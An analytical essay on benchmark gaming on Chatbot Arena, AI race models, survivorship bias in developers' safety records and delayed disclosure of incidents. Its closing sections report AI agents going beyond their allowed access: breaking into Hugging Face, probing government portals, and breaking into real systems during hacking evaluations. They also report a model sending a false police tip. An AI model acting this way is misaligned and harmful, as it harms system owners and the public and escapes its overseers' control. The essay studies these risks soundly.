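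The researchers could not see the private variants' final scores, so they do not know how much Meta gained. They estimated the possible gain with a simulation, in which the best of 20 variants scored about 50 points more than a single entry would have. A summary box in the same paper gives a gain of about 100 points from only ten variants. Since the best of 20 lies 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of 50 points implies a standard deviation of about 27 points among the variants' scores. A gain of 100 points from ten variants would require a standard deviation of about 65 points.

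In live leaderboard tests, two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But a developer that could publish only the higher score would gain several places without improving the model. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

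LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers chose the spread in their simulation arbitrarily, and that this choice determines the result. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new users vote. LMArena also denies favouring large companies. It says that its testing policy has been public since March 2024, that any developer may enter private variants if there is capacity, and that it helped Cohere test nine models before release.

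*Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note, explains much of the gap between the two estimates. When a developer tests many variants, the top scorer may be better than the others or may only have been lucky. The note treats only luck as bias, because benchmarks are meant partly to help developers find their best model. LMArena's 11-point estimate measures the effect of luck among identical models, while the simulation by Singh and her colleagues also lets the variants differ in ability.

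LMArena is right that fresh votes will remove the luck, but the leaderboard will still rank the best of one company's 27 variants against a typical attempt by a company that entered only one. Singh and colleagues add that the version on the leaderboard may not be the one available to customers, in which case even a real improvement may never reach them.

LMArena first answered publicly that it publishes scores only for models that developers release. Willison replied that outsiders would have learned from the withdrawn scores how well a company was doing at building useful models. A developer may also withhold a strong model because it considers the model dangerous, and then the developer's public record understates its ability.

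The leaderboard may also reinforce success by giving leading developers more data. Singh and her colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI received about 40 percent of the data from Chatbot Arena, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared about 30 percent. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but it gained little on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI model as the judge, so the experiment does not show how much a developer would gain on the leaderboard.

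In its reply, LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly. Singh and her colleagues had found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons without any announcement, while the official list of retired models had 47. LMArena also said that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. That would reduce the effect of luck, but LMArena did not agree to the researchers' request to publish the withdrawn scores. The researchers later presented their paper, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. In the conference abstract, they still report the 27 variants but attribute them to "one provider" without naming Meta.

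### What luck cannot explain

Luck is a poor explanation for large gains that recur on different tests. If ten developers were equally able, the chance that the same one would come first on every test would be 1 in 100 for three independent tests and 1 in 10,000 for five. These odds assume that luck on one test is unrelated to luck on the others, so they do not apply to tests that share questions or that a developer has trained for.

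The Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.0 (confidence interval 147.3 to 156.3), and its GPT-5.5 Pro, released eight months later, scores 161.3 (158.4 to 170.3). The intervals do not overlap, so ordinary measurement error is very unlikely to explain the gap.

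An index of this kind can also serve as a check on a single leaderboard. A version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena in April 2025, but Maverick's success with Arena voters did not carry over to a broader set of tests. Epoch scores Maverick at 133.0, almost 9 points below Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released six weeks earlier, and the two models' intervals do not overlap.

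Epoch's index also has weaknesses. Developers may publish only their flattering results, so Epoch AI also runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards, and reports the results whether or not they are flattering. This reduces cherry-picking but cannot correct for developers that train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. The index also has no scores for some models from less prominent developers, including 01.AI's Yi-Lightning and Reka's Flash 3, though it lacks scores for a few OpenAI models too.

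### Brief leads and lasting positions

GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 changes of leader through June 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports a median stay at the top of about seven weeks since then.

Luck alone would not produce this much turnover. If all 168 models in the index were equally able and were released one after another, the first would hold the record by default, the second would have a 1 in 2 chance of taking it, the third a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. These chances add up to fewer than five expected changes of leader, with less than one in the second half of the releases. The lead has kept changing because developers have kept releasing better models.

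The order at the very top is much less reliable. Epoch counts even the smallest increase in the score as a new lead, and it recalculates old scores as new data come in. ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 took first place when it came out in June 2026, with 161 points to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160. In a later Epoch table, GPT-5.5 Pro leads again, 161.3 to 161.0, though neither company had done anything to change the order.

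Epoch's scores from mid-2026 show how much more certain some differences are than others.

| Model | Developer | Released | Score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 2026 | 161.3 | 158.4–170.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | 161.0 | 158.2–169.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | February 2026 | 155.1 | 152.5–163.0 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | April 2026 | 154.6 | 151.1–162.4 |
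| GLM-5.2 | Zhipu | June 2026 | 152.7 | 149.0–159.7 |
| Grok 4.3 Beta | xAI | April 2026 | 148.9 | 146.2–155.3 |

Nobody can tell from these scores whether OpenAI or Anthropic had the better model. Both companies' models were clearly ahead of Grok 4.3 Beta, because its whole interval lies below theirs. The models in between are harder to rank because their intervals overlap with those above and below them.

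Anthropic's history is a good reason to pay more attention to the leading group than to the leader. Anthropic did not lead the index between September 2024, when OpenAI's o1-mini overtook Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and June 2026. On 5 February 2026, it released Claude Opus 4.6, which has a score of 155.6, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which has a score of 155.9. The 0.3-point difference is far too small to rank one developer above the other, but someone who counted only first places would conclude that Anthropic had fallen behind for almost two years.

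To stay in the leading group, a developer must build one strong model after another, and each success makes luck a less likely explanation. A long stay is therefore good evidence that the developer can produce capable models. It is weaker evidence of unusual skill, because the developer also had to pay for each model, and a less wealthy rival may never have had a second attempt.

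## Whether competition keeps the safer or the riskier developers

Whether a developer that has stayed in the leading group is also likely to be careful depends on why other developers left. Some may be careless developers that failed after causing harm, because customers sued or went elsewhere and regulators stepped in. Others may have left because they were careful. Safety testing takes staff, computing power and time, and a developer that does a lot of it can run out of money or release its model months after its rivals. Both can happen in the same industry at the same time. As a group, the survivors are safer than the original entrants only if harm drives out a larger share of careless developers than the time and money put into safety drives out of careful ones.

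Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes an economic model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a firm can go bankrupt from either poor profits or the cost of an accident. A firm takes a lot of care, sometimes more than is efficient, if it mainly fears an accident, but too little if it mainly fears poor profits, because spending on safety brings bankruptcy closer. Trout thinks that many AI start-ups worry more about falling behind competitors than about paying for a rare disaster. He cites studies of other industries in which firms with thin margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries, though he adds that other effects of a tight budget could explain those findings.

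Evans and Gilpatric predict how a firm in difficulty will adapt its behavior, but not which firms will survive. The best-known models of the AI race have the same limitation.

### When the most capable team wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI system. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

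A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. By cutting its safety level by a small amount, ε, a team raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to it. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

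s × e / μ = 1 / n, which gives s = μ / (e × n)

The safety level cannot go above 1. With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams would each choose a safety level of 0.5, which makes the probability of disaster 50 percent. Five teams would each choose 0.2, which raises it to 80 percent.

Knowing about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If μ = 2, two fully hostile teams take complete precautions when neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If each team knows only its own capability, the formulas give a 33 percent probability of disaster. If both teams know both capabilities, the probability rises to 42 percent, because a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to take fewer precautions. Real developers can follow one another's progress on public leaderboards, so they are probably closest to the last case.

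The race makes every team less careful, but it does not select careless teams, because the most capable team always wins. When nobody knows any capabilities, all teams, including the winner, choose the same safety level. When each team knows only its own capability, stronger teams take more care, so the winner is also the safest team. With two hostile teams and μ = 1, the average safety level is 0.25 across both teams and 0.33 for the winner. Studying only the winners of such races would therefore make the teams seem more careful than they were.

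Armstrong and colleagues offer no data for their assumptions. They assume that one system decides the race, that each added unit of safety always reduces capability by one unit, and that teams work out their best response to one another. They suggest, however, that real teams could reach the same point by gradually cutting their precautions.

### When unsafe conduct spreads

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of 100 developers that race in pairs and tend to copy the strategies that earn the most. A safe developer needs W rounds to finish, and an unsafe one works s times as fast. The first to finish wins a prize, B. The two developers also share a small market income each round, and safe developers pay for their precautions out of their share. An unsafe developer has a probability p of a setback that wipes out all its earnings. It also loses a round's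 income whenever someone discovers that it is unsafe.

If the race is short and the prize is very large, the small income hardly matters. The table shows the average payoffs per round when unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast and p is 0.6. The unit is B/W, the prize divided by the number of rounds a safe developer needs.

| Developer's choice | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
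| Safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 0.6 | 0.3 |

An unsafe developer that races a safe one earns 0.6, which is its chance of avoiding a setback (0.4) times its speed (1.5). Two unsafe developers are equally likely to win, so each earns half as much, 0.3. A developer earns more by being unsafe whatever its rival does, but when both are unsafe, each earns less than if both were safe.

When p is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33 percent at this speed, developers as a group earn more if all of them are safe. Safe conduct spreads through the population only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 percent, because the safe row of the table has the higher total only above that point. Between 33 and 78 percent, unsafe conduct takes over even though everyone would earn more if all were safe. Adding more competitors to the race widens that range.

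Below 33 percent, Han and colleagues regard unsafe development as the better outcome and would not regulate it. But they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to people outside the race.

The result also depends on the length of the race. In a very long race, the income from each round matters more than reaching the prize quickly, and the safe strategies win at a setback risk of 60 percent. One of these is a conditional strategy in which the developer starts safe and then copies its rival's last move.

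No developer leaves the race in this model either. A developer that loses everything stays in the population and can copy a more successful one, so unsafe conduct spreads through imitation. The same equations could describe failed developers being replaced by newcomers that imitate the winners. The survivors would then be the unsafe developers, but this reading would need evidence about real exits. Han and colleagues built a theoretical model because data on the AI race are hard to get, and they chose the speed advantage of 1.5 and the costs of precaution themselves.

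### Paying regulators to look

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds private regulators to the race. A government licenses companies to inspect AI developers, and each regulator decides whether to invest in good detection. In the main example, a good regulator catches 60 percent of unsafe developers and a poor one catches none. A developer that is caught must slow to half the speed of a safe one. Developers can see which kind of regulator they face before they choose how to behave.

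With a poor regulator, unsafe developers win under the conditions that Han and colleagues found. At a speed advantage of 1.5, they win whenever the risk of disaster is below about 78 percent. Good regulators can change this, but they have to cover their costs. Suppose that investing in detection costs a regulator 1 unit and the government pays the regulator a bounty of 1.2 units for every unsafe developer caught. Developers act safely when they see a good regulator, so it catches nobody and loses 1 unit, while a poor regulator breaks even. Regulators therefore stop investing, and developers go back to acting unsafely.

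Bova and colleagues prefer a rule that pays every regulator the 1.2 units in advance and takes the money back from any that misses an unsafe developer. A good regulator then makes 0.2 units, while a poor one, whose developers become unsafe, makes nothing. In the simulations, many but not all regulators invest under this rule.

The scheme works only if the government can later find the unsafe developers that a regulator missed. Bova and colleagues accept that the government would therefore have to keep monitoring the industry itself. They also concede that large AI companies may plan ahead more than a model of imitation allows.

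### A race between volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They analysed the choices of 338 online participants, who played in pairs as competing companies. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid more for that round. Each game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 1 in 5 chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won a prize but could lose everything, with a probability that rose with the share of unsafe choices to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

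The results supported neither of the study's two main preregistered predictions. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent did not play noticeably more safely than those facing 60 percent, and a separate test of players' appetite for risk did not predict their choices.

The finding in the title comes from later, exploratory analysis. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just made one. The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just played safe, the player in front was less likely to switch to unsafe play, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. When a player had just made an unsafe choice and the opponent a safe one, the estimates point slightly in the opposite direction. The Future of Life Institute,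 which campaigns on AI risk, funded part of this research and of the 2019 model.

Volunteers who won made unsafe choices more often than those who lost, the opposite of the result in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The volunteers all moved at the same speed unless they took risks, so risk was the only way to get ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams differ in capability, and the strongest can be careful and still win. Among real developers, competition is therefore more likely to favour risk-takers when rivals are evenly matched.

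### One hundred developers

The models leave out exits. Suppose instead that 50 careful and 50 careless developers enter a market, and that any accident puts a developer out of business. Careful developers never have accidents, while careless ones have a 20 percent chance of an accident in each period. In the first period, accidents remove 10 careless developers. The market then has 50 careful and 40 careless developers, which raises the careful share from 50 to 56 percent.

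Then the developers need new funding. The careless ones have spent less on testing and achieved more with their money, so investors fund 60 percent of them and only 30 percent of the careful ones. That leaves 24 careless and 15 careful developers. None of these 39 survivors has an accident on record, yet only 38 percent are careful, compared with 50 percent at the start.

If careless developers keep their 20 percent accident risk, the survivors' expected accident rate in the next period is 24/39 × 20 percent, or 12.3 percent. This is higher than the original hundred's expected rate of 10 percent, even though the survivors have a better record than that group.

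The funding round alone causes this reversal. Had investors kept 60 percent of both groups, there would be 30 careful and 24 careless survivors, with an expected accident rate of 8.9 percent. The survivors are safer than the original group if investors keep more than 48 percent of the careful developers. This is because accidents leave 80 percent of the careless group and investors keep 60 percent of those, so 48 percent of the careless group survives.

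This kind of selection also works well only if accidents put developers out of business. If only half of them did, 45 careless developers would reach the funding round and 27 would survive it. The survivors' expected accident rate would then be 12.9 percent, and the break-even point would rise to 54 percent.

The direction of the bias therefore depends on how often harm puts a developer out of business and how much taking precautions lowers a developer's chance of getting funded. Nobody has measured either for AI developers, and the figures of 60 and 30 percent are invented.

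### A false trade-off between safety and capability

All the race models assume that safety slows developers down. Comparing the capability and safety of today's developers is an unreliable test of this assumption, because it can show a trade-off that does not exist.

Suppose that capability and safety are unrelated among 100 new developers, with 25 strong in both, 25 strong only in capability, 25 strong only in safety, and 25 weak in both. Investors like strong models, and some customers like good safety practices, so a developer with either strength can usually stay in the market, while a developer with neither usually has to leave.

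| Capability | Safety | Started | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 25 | 20 |
| High | Low | 25 | 15 |
| Low | High | 25 | 15 |
| Low | Low | 25 | 5 |

At the start, half of the highly capable developers and half of the less capable ones had good safety practices. Among the survivors, 20 of the 35 highly capable developers (57 percent) have them, compared with 15 of the 20 less capable ones (75 percent). None of the developers gave up safety to gain capability, although the difference makes it look as if they did. The less capable survivors look unusually safe because good safety practices kept most of them in business.

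Statisticians call this collider bias. Capability and safety both affect survival, so looking only at survivors can create a false link between them. The link appears here because one strength makes up for the lack of the other. If each weakness separately halved a developer's chance of surviving, the four groups would have 20, 10, 10 and 5 survivors, and two thirds of the survivors would have good safety practices among both the more capable and the less capable developers.

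The leading companies do not show an obvious trade-off between safety and capability. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the three with the highest safety grades from the Future of Life Institute were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which also make the strongest models in Epoch AI's index. Collider bias would tend to hide such a positive link, so the link may be stronger among all developers than among the survivors. The link does not show that safety helps a developer build better models, because rich companies can afford to spend more on both.

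### Commitments that depend on rivals

The weakened pause pledges at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta are the clearest sign so far that developers adapt to competition. Axios reported in July 2026 that the institute's reviewers accused the companies of "moving the goalposts". Several of the reviewers are prominent advocates of stronger action on AI risk, so their description is not neutral, but anyone can check it by comparing the old and new versions of the published policies.

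*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 13 organisations had published frameworks for managing severe risks from their models by October 2025. At least six of these organisations, explicitly or by implication, judged a model's risk partly against what competitors' models could already do.

Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in response to a competitor only in an extreme emergency and after consulting governments. From October 2024, the policy said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also press for regulation in the United States. OpenAI had no such clause in 2023 but added one in April 2025, promising to announce any change and to remain more protective than the other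 developer.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that statement in September, though it could still adjust its security if public models with similar capabilities had weaker protection. There is less evidence that Microsoft's and Amazon's safeguards depend on what other developers do, because their frameworks mainly compare a model with other available tools and information.

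There is a reasonable argument for these clauses. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model without safeguards, a criminal can use that one, and expensive safeguards on a second model prevent little harm. Williams and colleagues reply that a company can rarely be sure of the facts. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections while it was still unsure whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold, and a company knows far less about a competitor's model than about its own. The argument also fails for accidents that increase with the number of users, such as harmful health advice, because a second unsafe model reaches additional people.

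Small concessions can also add up. If each release raises the accepted level of risk by 5 percent over the last, 15 releases will more than double it, although no single step looks serious.

These clauses resemble the conditional strategy in Han and colleagues' model, in which a developer starts safe and then copies its rival. Real developers have to guess what a rival has done, whereas those in the model always see it. A company that underestimates a competitor's safeguards may therefore lower its own without cause and give the competitor a real reason to do the same.

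Anthropic and OpenAI have policy clauses that list other developers' conduct as a ground for changing their own. This makes competition the more likely reason for rewriting their policies, though a company may also decide that its original threshold was badly designed. Such a clause does not prove that a company has lowered any safeguard.

### Whether buyers, courts and insurers reward safety

Competition can also make developers more careful if customers notice the difference. Trout separates accidents that harm a developer's customers from those that harm outsiders. Chatbots that invent facts are an example of the first kind. Businesses hesitate to use these chatbots for important work, so a developer that solved the problem would gain a large advantage, and Trout assumes that AI companies invest heavily in solving it.

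Williams and colleagues add that a reputation for safety may attract customers, business partners and skilled staff, prepare a company for future regulation and protect it after an incident. These benefits are plausible, but Williams and colleagues do not quantify them. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's index was already affecting discussions inside AI companies. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and four of the companies weakened their pledges despite their interest in good grades.

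Customers have much less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mainly hurt other people. Trout's example is a model that escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes. The victims are not the developer's customers and cannot punish it by taking their business elsewhere, so the courts have to make the developer pay.

A court cannot collect more than a developer owns. A start-up with $100 million in assets might have a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage would be $100 million a year, but the start-up's own expected loss would be only $1 million. A precaution that costs $5 million and halves the risk would save society $50 million a year but save the start-up only $500,000, so a start-up that considers only its own assets would not buy it. Trout notes that research on environmental damage has found strong evidence of this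 effect.

In 2025 Trout considered what would happen if a court ordered an AI developer to pay $20 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could afford it, but many start-ups probably could not, and he was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic have since raised enough money to make bankruptcy less likely, but smaller developers are still at risk. A lawsuit is most likely to drive a small developer out of business, even if a large one is equally careless. Trout also concluded that limited assets are not the industry's main problem, because the race for market share also affects rich developers' decisions.

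Insurance could correct some of this by turning a rare, enormous bill into a yearly premium. If the premium depended on a developer's safety practices, careless developers would pay more before anything went wrong. In the example of the hundred developers, the careless companies would then have less of an advantage in raising money. Insurers also have no stake in which of their customers wins, so they can fund safety work that helps all of them. American car insurers, for example, jointly fund an institute that tests vehicles and develops safer technology.

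Insurers are not yet doing this for AI disasters. According to Trout, brokers expect existing policies to cover most losses so far, such as those from false answers or copyright violations. These policies almost certainly exclude war, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and more insurers are adding exclusions for AI. Trout wants governments to require the main developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer they jointly own. His employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, might benefit from such a requirement, though it did not fund his research. Critics of the general idea point to insurers that set premiums too low to win customers, or that rewarded companies for completing checklists rather than reducing risk.

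Buyers are therefore the most likely of the three to reward safety at present, but they mostly reward protection against faults that affect them. Competition may well keep the developers with the most reliable products while doing little to remove those that neglect rare disasters. A surviving developer's good record on everyday faults is weak evidence about how it handles catastrophic risk.

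## What a clean safety record shows when failed developers are missing

A developer with no serious accidents may be careful, or it may have been lucky so far. Surgeons face the same uncertainty about a new operation that has gone well every time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) wrote *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons who were reporting no deaths, and sometimes no complications at all, after keyhole operations. They recommended the statistician Hanley's rule that if something has not happened in n cases, and n is above 30, its probability is at most about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence.

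The rule can be applied to AI developers by counting developer-years. Nine developers observed for five years supply 45. If each has a probability p of a serious accident in any year, the chance of no accidents in 45 developer-years is (1 − p)^45. That chance is 5 percent when p is 6.4 percent and lower when p is higher, so 6.4 percent is the exact upper limit. The short rule gives 3/45, or 6.7 percent.

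The true risk may be far below the upper limit, so the limit is not an estimate of it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the limit as a cautious estimate can lead to errors in later calculations, and recommends combining the record with whatever else is known. Suppose an analyst initially considers yearly risks of 1 percent and 10 percent equally likely. After 45 clean developer-years, she should give the higher figure a probability of about 1 percent.

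*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the rule becomes more pessimistic when analysts combine several limits. If 45 developer-years pass without any of five kinds of accident, the upper limit on the risk of each kind is 6.4 percent. Adding the five limits gives 32 percent, but applying the rule once to all five kinds together gives 6.4 percent.

The calculation assumes that every developer has the same risk every year, that outsiders would have heard of any accident, and that nobody dropped a developer from the sample because it had an accident. It also assumes that accidents at different developers are independent, which is doubtful because developers copy one another's methods and use the same suppliers.

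Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, ran tests in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke into real computer systems. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that its spokesperson called the three cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". Constantin (2026) reported a fourth case, involving Google, in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*. Because the four cases share a supplier and an issue, they are closer to one failure than to four. For the same reason, a clean year at four clients of one supplier is weaker evidence than a clean year at four unconnected companies. In the extreme case, where an accident would happen at all nine developers or none, five clean years provide only five independent observations, and the upper limit rises from 6.4 to 45 percent.

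### When accidents remove developers

An accident can also put a developer out of business, and a sample of survivors then omits the accident. Suppose 100 developers each have a 10 percent chance of an accident in a year, and 90 percent of accidents force the developer to close. On average, 90 developers have a clean year and 10 have an accident. Nine of those ten close, so an observer at the end of the year finds 91 developers, 90 of them with clean records.

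In general, if p is the yearly probability of an accident and r is the probability that an accident removes the developer, the chance of a clean year among the developers still observed is:

(1 − p) / (1 − p × r)

Over ten years, with p at 10 percent, the chance of a clean record is 35 percent if accidents never remove developers and 90 percent if they remove nine developers in ten. A developer with no risk would certainly have a clean record. A clean decade is therefore 2.9 times as likely for a riskless developer as for a risky one in the first case, but only 1.1 times as likely in the second.

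The last column of the table applies the formula to the earlier sample, assuming that all 45 clean developer-years come from developers chosen because they are still active.

| Chance that an accident removes the developer | Chance of a clean decade among survivors, at 10 percent yearly risk | Evidence for a riskless developer over this one | Upper limit from 45 clean developer-years |
|---|---|---|---|
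| 0 | 35% | 2.9 to 1 | 6.4% |
| 50% | 58% | 1.7 to 1 | 12% |
| 90% | 90% | 1.1 to 1 | 41% |
| 100% | 100% | 1 to 1 | None |

In the bottom row, every survivor has a clean record whatever the risk, so the records contain no information about the risk. Even if accidents remove only 90 percent of the developers that have them, the analyst choosing between a 1 percent and a 10 percent risk would learn much less. Her probability for the higher risk should fall from 50 percent to 39 percent after 45 clean years from survivors, not to 1 percent.

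She can avoid the problem by naming the developers in advance and following all of them. Suppose 100 developers each have a 10 percent chance of an accident each year, and nine in ten accidents force the developer to close. After ten years, about 39 will still be active, and about 35 of those will have clean records. A developer picked from the survivors has a 90 percent chance of a clean record, while one picked at the start has a 35 percent chance of surviving with a clean record. The 35 percent figure would be the same if accidents never closed any developer, because an accident spoils the record whether or not the developer closes.

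The survival of the developer she named at the start is evidence that it is riskless. A riskless developer is certain to survive, while a risky one has a 39 percent chance, so the riskless developer is 2.6 times as likely to survive. The clean record multiplies this ratio by 1.1, to 2.9. If a developer is picked because it survived, its survival is no longer evidence, and only the factor of 1.1 is left.

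Real developers also leave because they run out of money. If those exits are unrelated to safety, the analyst can count each developer's clean years up to the day it left. But if investors drop careful developers more often, as in the example of the hundred developers, the formula does not correct for that.

### Disasters that would leave no observers

A large enough disaster would remove the people keeping the record as well as the developer. Philosophers call the gap this leaves in the historical record the "anthropic shadow". (The word "anthropic" refers to human beings here, and not to the AI company.)

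In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue that this gap makes people underestimate the risk of natural catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. Their basic model, which Ćirković first presented in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), has the same structure as the clean-record formula. They suppose that there is a 50 percent chance of a supervolcanic eruption in some period and a 10 percent chance that humanity survives it. Half of all possible histories then have no eruption, and another 5 percent have one that people survive. Survivors will therefore find an eruption in their past only 5 times in 55, or about 9 percent of the time, although the true probability is 5.5 times as high.

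As the chance of surviving an eruption falls towards zero, this ratio grows without limit. Ćirković and his colleagues conclude that nobody should trust historical estimates for events that would certainly kill everyone. They apply this to a well-known argument by the physicists Hut and Rees that particle accelerators are safe because cosmic rays with more energy than any accelerator have struck the Earth and Moon for some 4.5 billion years without destroying them. Ćirković and his colleagues reply that if cosmic rays had destroyed them, nobody would be here to observe it.

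They recommend evidence that does not depend on human survival. For instance, astronomers can count the asteroids near Earth's orbit instead of relying only on craters.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) agrees that survivors of a dangerous history will usually see fewer catastrophes than the true risk would suggest. But their survival is also evidence that the risk was low, and he argues that the two effects cancel out, so the observed frequency is a fair guide to the true one if the record is long enough.

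A numerical example shows the cancellation. Suppose that humanity has lived through 11 generations with one eruption, that each eruption has a 90 percent chance of killing everyone, and that the chance of an eruption per generation is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. Among histories in which humanity survives, 39 percent have exactly one eruption at the higher risk and 10 percent at the lower, which favours the higher risk by about 4 to 1. But humanity had only a 0.14 percent chance of surviving that long at the higher risk, against 39 percent at the lower, which favours the lower risk by about 280 to 1. Together, these two factors favour the lower risk by 72 to 1.

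Thomas believes his opponents have left out the second step. He compares the problem to flipping a coin while a dog watches, where the dog sometimes barks when it sees heads. Once the person flipping the coin has counted the heads, the dog's silence adds no evidence about whether the coin is fair. Likewise, once people know how many eruptions there were, the fact that none was fatal adds no evidence about how often eruptions happen. *Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a similar argument with an imaginary planet where the colour of the sky depends on past catastrophes. The colour gives the inhabitants no information beyond their historical record.

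The obvious objection is that people could never have observed their own extinction. Thomas answers by imagining a Martian who would have existed whatever happened on Earth. Unlike a human, she could have discovered that an eruption had wiped out the Earth's population. But she and a human have the same evidence about eruptions, so Thomas thinks they should reach the same estimate. He admits that this step depends on disputed questions about how people should reason from the fact that they exist, though he defends his own answers.

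Thomas's argument that humanity's survival can count as evidence does not apply to developers that an analyst chose because they had survived. He gives the example of a researcher who looks for ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet. Their long lives are little or no evidence that the diet is healthy, because the researcher would have found some centenarians anyway. If the researcher had chosen ten people on the diet at random when they were young, and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence. Developers chosen because they survived are like the first group, so their survival is little or no evidence of safety.

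Thomas treats years without a fatal AI disaster as ordinary clean years, but there have been few of them. Five such years only put an upper limit of 45 percent on the annual risk, and even that limit assumes the risk stays constant as models become more capable. Ćirković and colleagues also say that history is generally a poor source of information about dangers that humans create, including AI. Both sides therefore have reason to put little weight on the short record.

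### Accidents that companies survive

Most known AI accidents have not put the developer out of business. In July 2026, OpenAI's autonomous AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI is still training models. The chance that an accident of this size would close a large company is therefore probably close to zero, though a smaller company such as Character.AI may not survive its legal troubles. When developers survive their accidents, a misleadingly clean record is more likely to result from accidents that are not yet public than from missing failed developers.

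The incidents that became public in autumn 2026 had often happened months earlier. The dates in the table come from Ortutay's *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), a later edition of that timeline (Associated Press, *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety*, 2026), and Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026).

| Incident | Happened | Became public | Delay | Made public by |
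|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents probe Hugging Face before the main breach | May | By 17 September | More than 100 days | Press report |
| Unidentified agents try to hack Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | 28 September | 123 and 111 days | Transluce, a research laboratory |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian health statistics portal | 18 June | 24 September | 98 days | Australia's prime minister |
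| Anthropic model sends a false tip to a Philadelphia police website | 18 July | 9 October | 83 days | Anthropic |

At the end of June, OpenAI's public record included none of the first three incidents. Only one of the four became public through the developer's own report. Transluce could not confidently link the Canadian attempts to OpenAI, although they resembled activity it had recently attributed to the company. An incident that cannot be confidently attributed may never enter any developer's record.

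Developers can disclose even a shared problem at different times. Irregular informed the four developers in late July, but they disclosed the problem separately over about seven weeks, with Google last, according to Constantin. During those weeks, Google's record looked cleaner than Anthropic's because Anthropic had disclosed earlier.

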